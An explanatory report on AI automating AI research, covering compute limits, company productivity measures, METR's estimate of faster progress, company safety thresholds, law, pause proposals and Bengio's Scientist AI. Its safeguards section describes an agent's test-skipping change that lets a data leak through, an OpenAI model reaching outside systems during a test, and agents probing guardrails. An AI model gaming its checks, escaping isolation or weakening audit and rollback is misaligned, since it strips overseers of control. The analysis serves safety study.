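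Some work would stay slow even if machines took it over from people. Training a leading model, for example, can take three months or more. Suppose each new model needs three months of research followed by three months of training. Making the research 100 times faster would shorten the cycle from six months to just over three, which only about doubles its speed. Developers could get around this limit by improving one model repeatedly after its main training, or by finding ways to train with less computation, but it is unclear how much either would help.

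A very large AI workforce does not remove such delays, because adding researchers does not make a training run finish sooner. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could already run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems need no more computing power than today's models. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers.

### Whether labour can replace computing power

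Researchers test most ideas about AI with experiments that need computing power. Companies can copy an AI system that does research almost immediately, but new chips and data centres take years to build. The case for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone therefore depends on whether more or better researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power.

Suppose a company can run 100 experiments a month, each using 1% as much computing power as its largest training run. It then improves its software so that every run achieves what used to take ten times the computing power. If the company can still learn what works by training models only as capable as those in its old experiments, each experiment needs a tenth as much computing power, and it can run 1,000 a month. But if a useful experiment must always use 1% as much computing power as the largest run, the company can still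 run only 100 a month, because its largest run uses as much computing power as before.

Researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, have generally taken a broader view of what labour can do. Tom Davidson of Forethought co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, which lists several ways around the shortage. Researchers could learn to predict large-scale results from small experiments, make experiments more efficient, or turn to ideas that need fewer of them. Some such predictions already work, since developers routinely estimate a large model's performance from much smaller ones.

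Epoch AI's researchers have tended to be more cautious. Ho and Whitfill called their essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Separately, in 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace computing power. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. Companies could help to settle this by disclosing how they divide their budgets between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

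### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

The growth models describe full automation, which no company has reached. In June 2026, Anthropic published several measures of its own progress toward full automation.

| Measure | Earlier result | Result in 2026 | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that a typical engineer adds each day | The 2024 level | 8 times as much | Counts lines, not their value |
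| Speedup of code that trains a small model | 3 times (May 2025) | 52 times (April) | Depends on how much room the starting code leaves |
| How often Claude picks a better next research step than a person did | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April) | Covers only cases where the person had taken a detour |

The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and the figure of 52 does not measure a speedup of real training. It considers comparisons on the same test more informative. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the training code four times faster. In under a year, Claude went from slightly below that speedup to far above it.

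An eightfold rise in code is hard to interpret. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding, and every piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding took no time, they could only double their output. In a July note on the website of METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, Thomas Kwa considered what else could explain the rise. Coding may have become at least 23 times faster, and researchers may have spent much of the time saved on other work. Or coding may have sped up less, and extra code may have been more useful than expected. Others at METR disagree with the analysis.

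Anthropic also asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Such answers are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. Direct experiments also have problems. When METR (2026) tried to compare programmers' work with and without AI, more of them refused to take part because they did not want to work without it, which probably made the measured benefit too small.

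Even an accurate productivity figure would not show how much faster AI itself improves. Anthropic has estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and suggests that about 5-fold would be enough, if that meant people doing the same work five times faster. It estimates that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies a figure of around 8-fold.

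ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) reports that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development by September, up from zero in February. People did about 90% of the work in collaboration with Claude, meaning it handled large parts under close direction, and it did none of the work fully autonomously. The share Claude led rose very fast, but it measures who does the work, and a company can hand over a quarter of its tasks without its research becoming a quarter faster.

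OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an automated "research intern". By this OpenAI means a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would occupy a skilled person for a few days. In mid-August, its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, they had worked less in total than the humans. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices.

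An agent's workday is not equivalent to a person's, and people often had to step in on the harder tasks. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments than ever in August, but the company's computing power had grown too, so AI agents were not the only possible cause. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these measures.

### Choosing what to work on

Much of the work people still do is deciding which problems and results matter. If AI cannot take over this work, Amdahl's law limits how much it can speed up research. For example, if these decisions take 5% of research time, automating everything else can make research at most 20 times faster. That would be an enormous change, but progress would not keep accelerating unless people also got better or faster at deciding.

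The 64% figure for next research steps is weak evidence that this limit is about to disappear, because it covers only cases where the person had made a mistake. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether each suggestion was better than what the researcher did. In 127 other cases, where the person had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

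Claude does better when people set the goal. In one project, Anthropic's agents worked on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

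Choosing the goals appears to be harder. Anthropic still sees large gaps between Claude and people here, and at OpenAI people set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. AI systems have shown some signs of progress. Chan and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which they were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed.

However, a system that builds its own successor has to decide which problems to work on, as well as predict how a given idea will turn out. One could therefore object that humans still do the part of the work that matters most.

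Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through brilliant new ideas. Most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. This is a good reason to expect faster progress even if Claude's judgement stays poor. The company also thinks models may acquire judgement, as they have acquired other abilities they once lacked, but it admits that nobody knows whether current training methods can produce it.

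### What researchers expect

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were at universities, and the rest were at other firms and nonprofits. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

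Most expected similar early stages. Seventeen described AI systems that first help with programming, then do parts of research on their own, and finally run whole research projects. One academic predicted that "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would then try to remove people from the process.

Researchers disagreed about what would happen next, and when. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. The company researchers know more about the latest systems, but their employers have a large stake in rapid progress, so it is hard to say whose view deserves more weight.

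They also disagreed about whether outsiders would have warning of it. Of the 20 who gave a clear view, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for their own use, and a fifth expected companies to release them. A company with limited computing power might gain more by using that power for research than by selling access to its models, and would avoid helping its competitors. Those who expected releases pointed out that companies need revenue to satisfy their investors. If companies keep these models to themselves, public models will be a poor guide to how fast AI is improving.

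The 25 participants are not a representative sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found many of them through papers and workshops on related subjects, and asked some participants to recommend others. People who take the idea seriously were probably more likely to accept. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a much larger survey in which the median AI researcher gave explosive growth a 20% chance within two years of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The two results are compatible because someone can consider a 20% chance of an explosion a very urgent risk.

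### Faster progress and runaway progress

AI can make research faster without setting off an explosion. Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press in a story carried by ABC News that progress speeds up as AI does more of the research, because AI works much faster than people. That difference in speed explains why replacing people would make research faster, but not why the pace would keep rising once AI did everything, which would require r to be above 1.

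A temporary speed-up can look like an explosion at first. Suppose AI takes over all the research and immediately cuts the time for a doubling from 12 months to 6. If r is 0.7, the next three doublings take 8.1, 10.9 and 14.6 months, so by the fourth doubling progress is slower than it was before AI took over. Anyone who measured only the first doubling would see progress at twice the old pace and might conclude that an explosion had begun.

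The best evidence that AI progress has sped up comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index combining many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration by the time of the study, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025.

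The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. It mostly covers tasks with clear answers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. Outsiders therefore cannot check much of the reasoning.

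Even so, the finding is hard to dismiss. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how the result surprised many forecasters, including Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic's estimate that doubling it would take a 40-fold gain in productivity looks too high, unless productivity rose about tenfold after its March survey.

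A doubling of the pace is not by itself evidence of a runaway process, because it has happened before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on a similar index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning. AI was doing little AI research at the time, and Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code until early 2025.

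Evidence of runaway progress would be a pace that kept rising without more people or computing power. The controlled test for recursion holds resources fixed in a similar way, by comparing improvers on equal budgets. Chan and colleagues think that AI's contribution had not reached the level needed for runaway progress by September 2026, but that newer systems were probably getting close. Outsiders can't easily tell, because the companies keep adding computers.

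Forecasts of full automation rest on even less evidence. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's index and found that Claude might lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The trend covers about six months at one company, and the remaining tasks are likely to be the hardest to automate. If the forecast came true, r would matter much more, and researchers could measure it directly instead of estimating it from the history of human research.

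## Limits that developers and governments set or propose

If a system can rewrite itself, its limits have to be kept where it cannot change them. Lenat learned this with EURISKO, when he had to move part of the code to where the program's heuristics could not modify it. Engineers now have more safeguards of this kind, and companies and governments have begun to write rules about when to apply them.

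### Safeguards around one proposed change

Pu and colleagues divide each round of self-improvement into four stages: diagnosing a weakness, proposing a change, evaluating it and applying it. Each safeguard below addresses a failure at one or more of these stages.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator the system cannot edit | Raising the score by changing the test | Faults the test does not measure |
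| Isolated execution | Damage or leaks during a trial | Harm that appears only in real use, and gaps in the isolation |
| Tests of safety as well as skill | Edits that raise skill but remove a limit | Failures nobody thought to test for |
| A record of every version | Changes that nobody can trace | False reasons for a change |
| Rollback to an earlier version | Faults that later versions would inherit | Effects outside the system |
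| Human approval of changes to the improver | A bad procedure that shapes later edits | Flaws the reviewer does not understand |

Suppose a coding agent runs a set of tests on every edit it considers making to itself. The tests take an hour, so it can consider 24 edits a day. It proposes to run only the tests for the files that an edit touches, which would take six minutes and allow 240 edits a day. This is a change to the improver, because it alters how the agent decides which later edits to accept.

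The agent submits the new code with its reasons, and the operators' software records both under the current version, 40. The old and new improvers then each work for a week from a copy of version 40, with equal budgets, on a computer with no internet access or stored passwords. A separate machine scores the agents they produce and returns only the totals. The old improver's best agent completes 52% of the tasks, and the new improver's best completes 58%.

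Those scores favour the change, but on 200 safety tasks the old improver's agent fails none and the new improver's agent fails nine. The security tests are in files that most edits never touch, so the quicker procedure rarely runs them. A human reviewer rejects the change. The agent then proposes a procedure that always runs the security tests. This procedure takes nine minutes and allows 160 edits a day. It passes both sets of tests, and the reviewer approves it as version 41.

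A month later, an engineer finds that the agent has accepted an edit that puts customers' details into error messages, which no test covered. The operators use the record to find when this began and restore version 40. That stops the leak but does not recover the details. If the agent has trained on its own work in the meantime, the operators must restore the old weights too. Pu and colleagues cite a survey that found little evidence of systems being repaired and then successfully resuming self-improvement. They also warn that a system able to edit its own audit or rollback procedures can weaken people's control over later changes, so these procedures need the same protection as the evaluator.

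The reviewer in this example approved the new procedure but not the edits it later accepted. Reading 160 edits a day at 20 minutes each would take 53 hours of work daily. People can review every change to an improver, but probably only a sample of its output.

Isolation can fail. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed outside systems during an internal hacking test. The company tightened its isolation and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. By November it was training models without internet access and automatically stopping any job whose model got online. It could also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). An agent that issues ten commands a second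 could issue 350 in that time, so being able to halt a model limits harm but doesn't prevent it.

OpenAI also monitors everything its Astra model does, including its written reasoning, and required the model to pass alignment tests before wider use inside the company. Such monitoring requires about 20% more computing, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

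### What triggers the companies' own rules

The safety policies of three leading developers set thresholds for AI that automates AI research: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was preparing a new version of its framework, so its entry here comes from version 2.

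| Company | Highest threshold for AI research | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | "fully automated AI R&D", shown by a superhuman research agent or by a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Models that could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress | Closer monitoring, security research and published risk reports; delay only in some competitive situations |
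| Google, version 3.1 | Models that "can fully automate the work of any team" improving AI at Google, at similar cost | Very strong security, and a reasoned safety case before release or risky internal use |

OpenAI's response is the strictest of the three, but a halt may be short. Its framework also requires a halt when a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, until OpenAI has specified safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached that threshold. Astra was the first model OpenAI had designated at that level, and the company prepared stronger safeguards for its release.

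The self-improvement threshold may also come too late. The faster pace counts only once it has lasted several months, so if each new generation takes four weeks, three could appear during a 12-week wait. The arrival of a superhuman research agent is supposed to give earlier warning, but *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI has not said how to recognise one. The critique also points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for dangers in biology and cybersecurity but not for self-improvement, so OpenAI itself judged whether the model had reached that threshold.

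OpenAI also has a lower threshold, called High, for models that help as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Reaching it requires stronger security but no halt. The automated "research intern" that OpenAI announced in September (Fortune, 2026) sounds similar. But OpenAI defines the intern by the tasks it can do and the threshold by how much a model helps the whole staff, so meeting one definition does not establish that a model meets the other.

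Anthropic defines "dramatic acceleration" as at least twice the rate of progress it would expect without significant help from AI. If better methods and more computing power make training nine times more effective in a normal year, a year at double the rate makes it 81 times more effective, the same as two normal years. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a steady pace does not count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI.

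No announcement covered here reports that a model has reached a threshold in the table. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of its AI research threshold, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast, which is very close to a doubling. This estimate does not show whether the current threshold has been crossed, because METR used a different baseline and its uncertainty range extended well below and above 2.

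Crossing the threshold would not necessarily make Anthropic pause. Earlier versions of its policy committed it to reducing risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, it has committed to delay only if it has a clear lead, or if its competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. It reasons that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. The weakness of this argument is that every company can make it, and if they all do, nobody stops. Anthropic remains free to pause in other cases and says it would strongly consider doing so. It also promises, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, to pursue the goals in its public safety roadmap, but says these are not "hard commitments".

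Google requires its safety case for release and for risky internal uses, such as automating AI research, but not for further development. Google usually checks for changes in a model's abilities after a round of additional training. An agent that learns by keeping notes, like Recursa, could become much more capable without that training, so it might not trigger the check.

### What the law requires

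In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to explain how its practices fit the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

The EU code of July 2025 lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess. It defines this as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and includes self-improvement and the autonomous creation of AI models among the possible causes. Developers who sign the code must evaluate their models for the risk, set criteria for how much of it is acceptable, and go ahead only if the model meets those criteria. They must also report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

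The developers write those criteria themselves, though the AI Office can question them. The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it must show by other means that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Act's binding articles require developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks" but set no threshold for self-improvement, though its preamble mentions models that copy themselves or train other models.

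California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It covers the risk that a model evades its developer's control, including when the company uses the model only internally. Covering internal use matters for self-improvement because a model that does AI research may never go on sale. But the law sets no threshold for self-improvement and lets companies decide what their frameworks require.

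### Calls to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* proposed that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Fortune (2026) described this as a call for an industry-wide pause, which goes further than asking for the option of one. The proposal would require several well-funded laboratories in more than one country to agree on what would start and end a slowdown, and to be able to check each other's compliance. *What’s Happening Now* quotes Anthropic's view that one company could pause immediately, but this would mainly "change who the front-runner is".

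In September, several AI executives joined a call to slow the technology's growth, according to ABC News. OpenAI had written that month that rapid recursive self-improvement was not necessarily "an outcome we should pursue", and that the decision whether to pursue it should depend on human control and democratic choice. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* then proposed shared international measurements and common rules for reporting incidents. A slowdown that depends on agreed triggers would need such measurements and rules, though they would not slow anyone down by themselves. Elon Musk had seemed keener to press ahead in March, when he said people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" in improving xAI's Grok models.

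Some critics doubt Anthropic's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the proposal came days after the company reportedly filed to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. A pause could also preserve a leading company's advantage. These possible motives are a reason to want outsiders to set and check the terms, but they do not show that the danger is unreal.

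The programmer Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2026), does not want a slowdown himself, but he suggested another way to slow self-improvement. He said the laboratory with the best model should give everyone else access to it but not use it for its own frontier research. Howard argued that the frontier would then stop advancing and power would be less concentrated. His scheme would reduce the leader's advantage, but it would not stop the frontier from advancing, because a rival could use the best model to build a better one.

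Rivalry between countries is a harder problem. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, compares the proposal to an extremely complex form of arms control and argues that the race cannot slow down. Each side would fear that the other was continuing in secret. If one laboratory stopped while another secretly worked at twice the normal pace for six months before inspectors found out, the second would gain a year's normal progress. Inspectors would have to detect cheating sooner as AI research became faster.

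Large data centres are hard to hide, so inspectors could probably check whether a country was building more of them. Checking what existing computers are doing is much harder, because the same chips can switch within a day from answering customers' questions to running automated AI research. To tell the difference, inspectors would need records of the work, which companies regard as trade secrets. Anthropic kept much of METR's evidence private for this reason. Anthropic's in-house institute plans to help develop ways to verify a pause, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

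A slowdown would also delay benefits, including new medicines and perhaps better methods for making AI safe. As a rough comparison, a delay that gives up one year out of a hundred years of benefits is worth accepting if it lowers the chance of losing all of them by more than about one percentage point. But this treats the years as interchangeable, when some people would die during the delay from diseases that could otherwise have been cured in time. A narrower agreement would delay fewer benefits. It could restrict automated AI research while letting companies keep using existing models to look for drugs.

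### Scientist AI

A slowdown would not change what kind of system developers eventually build. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and pioneer of neural networks, wants them to build one without goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain data and answer questions without trying to influence events.

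The system would have two parts. The first would propose theories that could explain the data and weight them by how well they fit and how simple they are, much as Solomonoff induction does. The second would use all the theories together to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The system would treat a text as evidence that somebody wrote it, not necessarily that it is true. If a website claimed that a supplement cures cancer, the system would learn that someone made the claim, and one of its theories might be that the person sells the supplement.

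Bengio and colleagues also want to use such a system as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm, and other software would block the action if the chance was too high. Suppose it gives 95% weight to a theory on which an action has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, and 5% to a theory on which the chance is 40%. The combined estimate is

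0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 40% ≈ 2.1%

If the limit is 1%, the guardrail blocks the action. A system that relied only on its favourite theory would have allowed it.

The main criticism of the Scientist AI is that a good enough question-answering system is easy to turn into an agent. Somebody can write a program that asks it which action would best achieve a goal, carries out the answer, reports the result and asks again. The surrounding program then supplies the goal, and the combined system may seek power even though the Scientist AI has no goals of its own. Companies would have a strong incentive to build such systems because agents save labour. For example, if a person spends ten minutes approving each of the 5,000 experiments in a search, the approvals alone take about 833 hours.

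Using the system only as a guardrail avoids this loop, but the guardrail then has to withstand an agent searching for actions that the guardrail will approve. If the guardrail's estimates are wrong for a few unusual actions, a capable agent that tries many possibilities is likely to find them.
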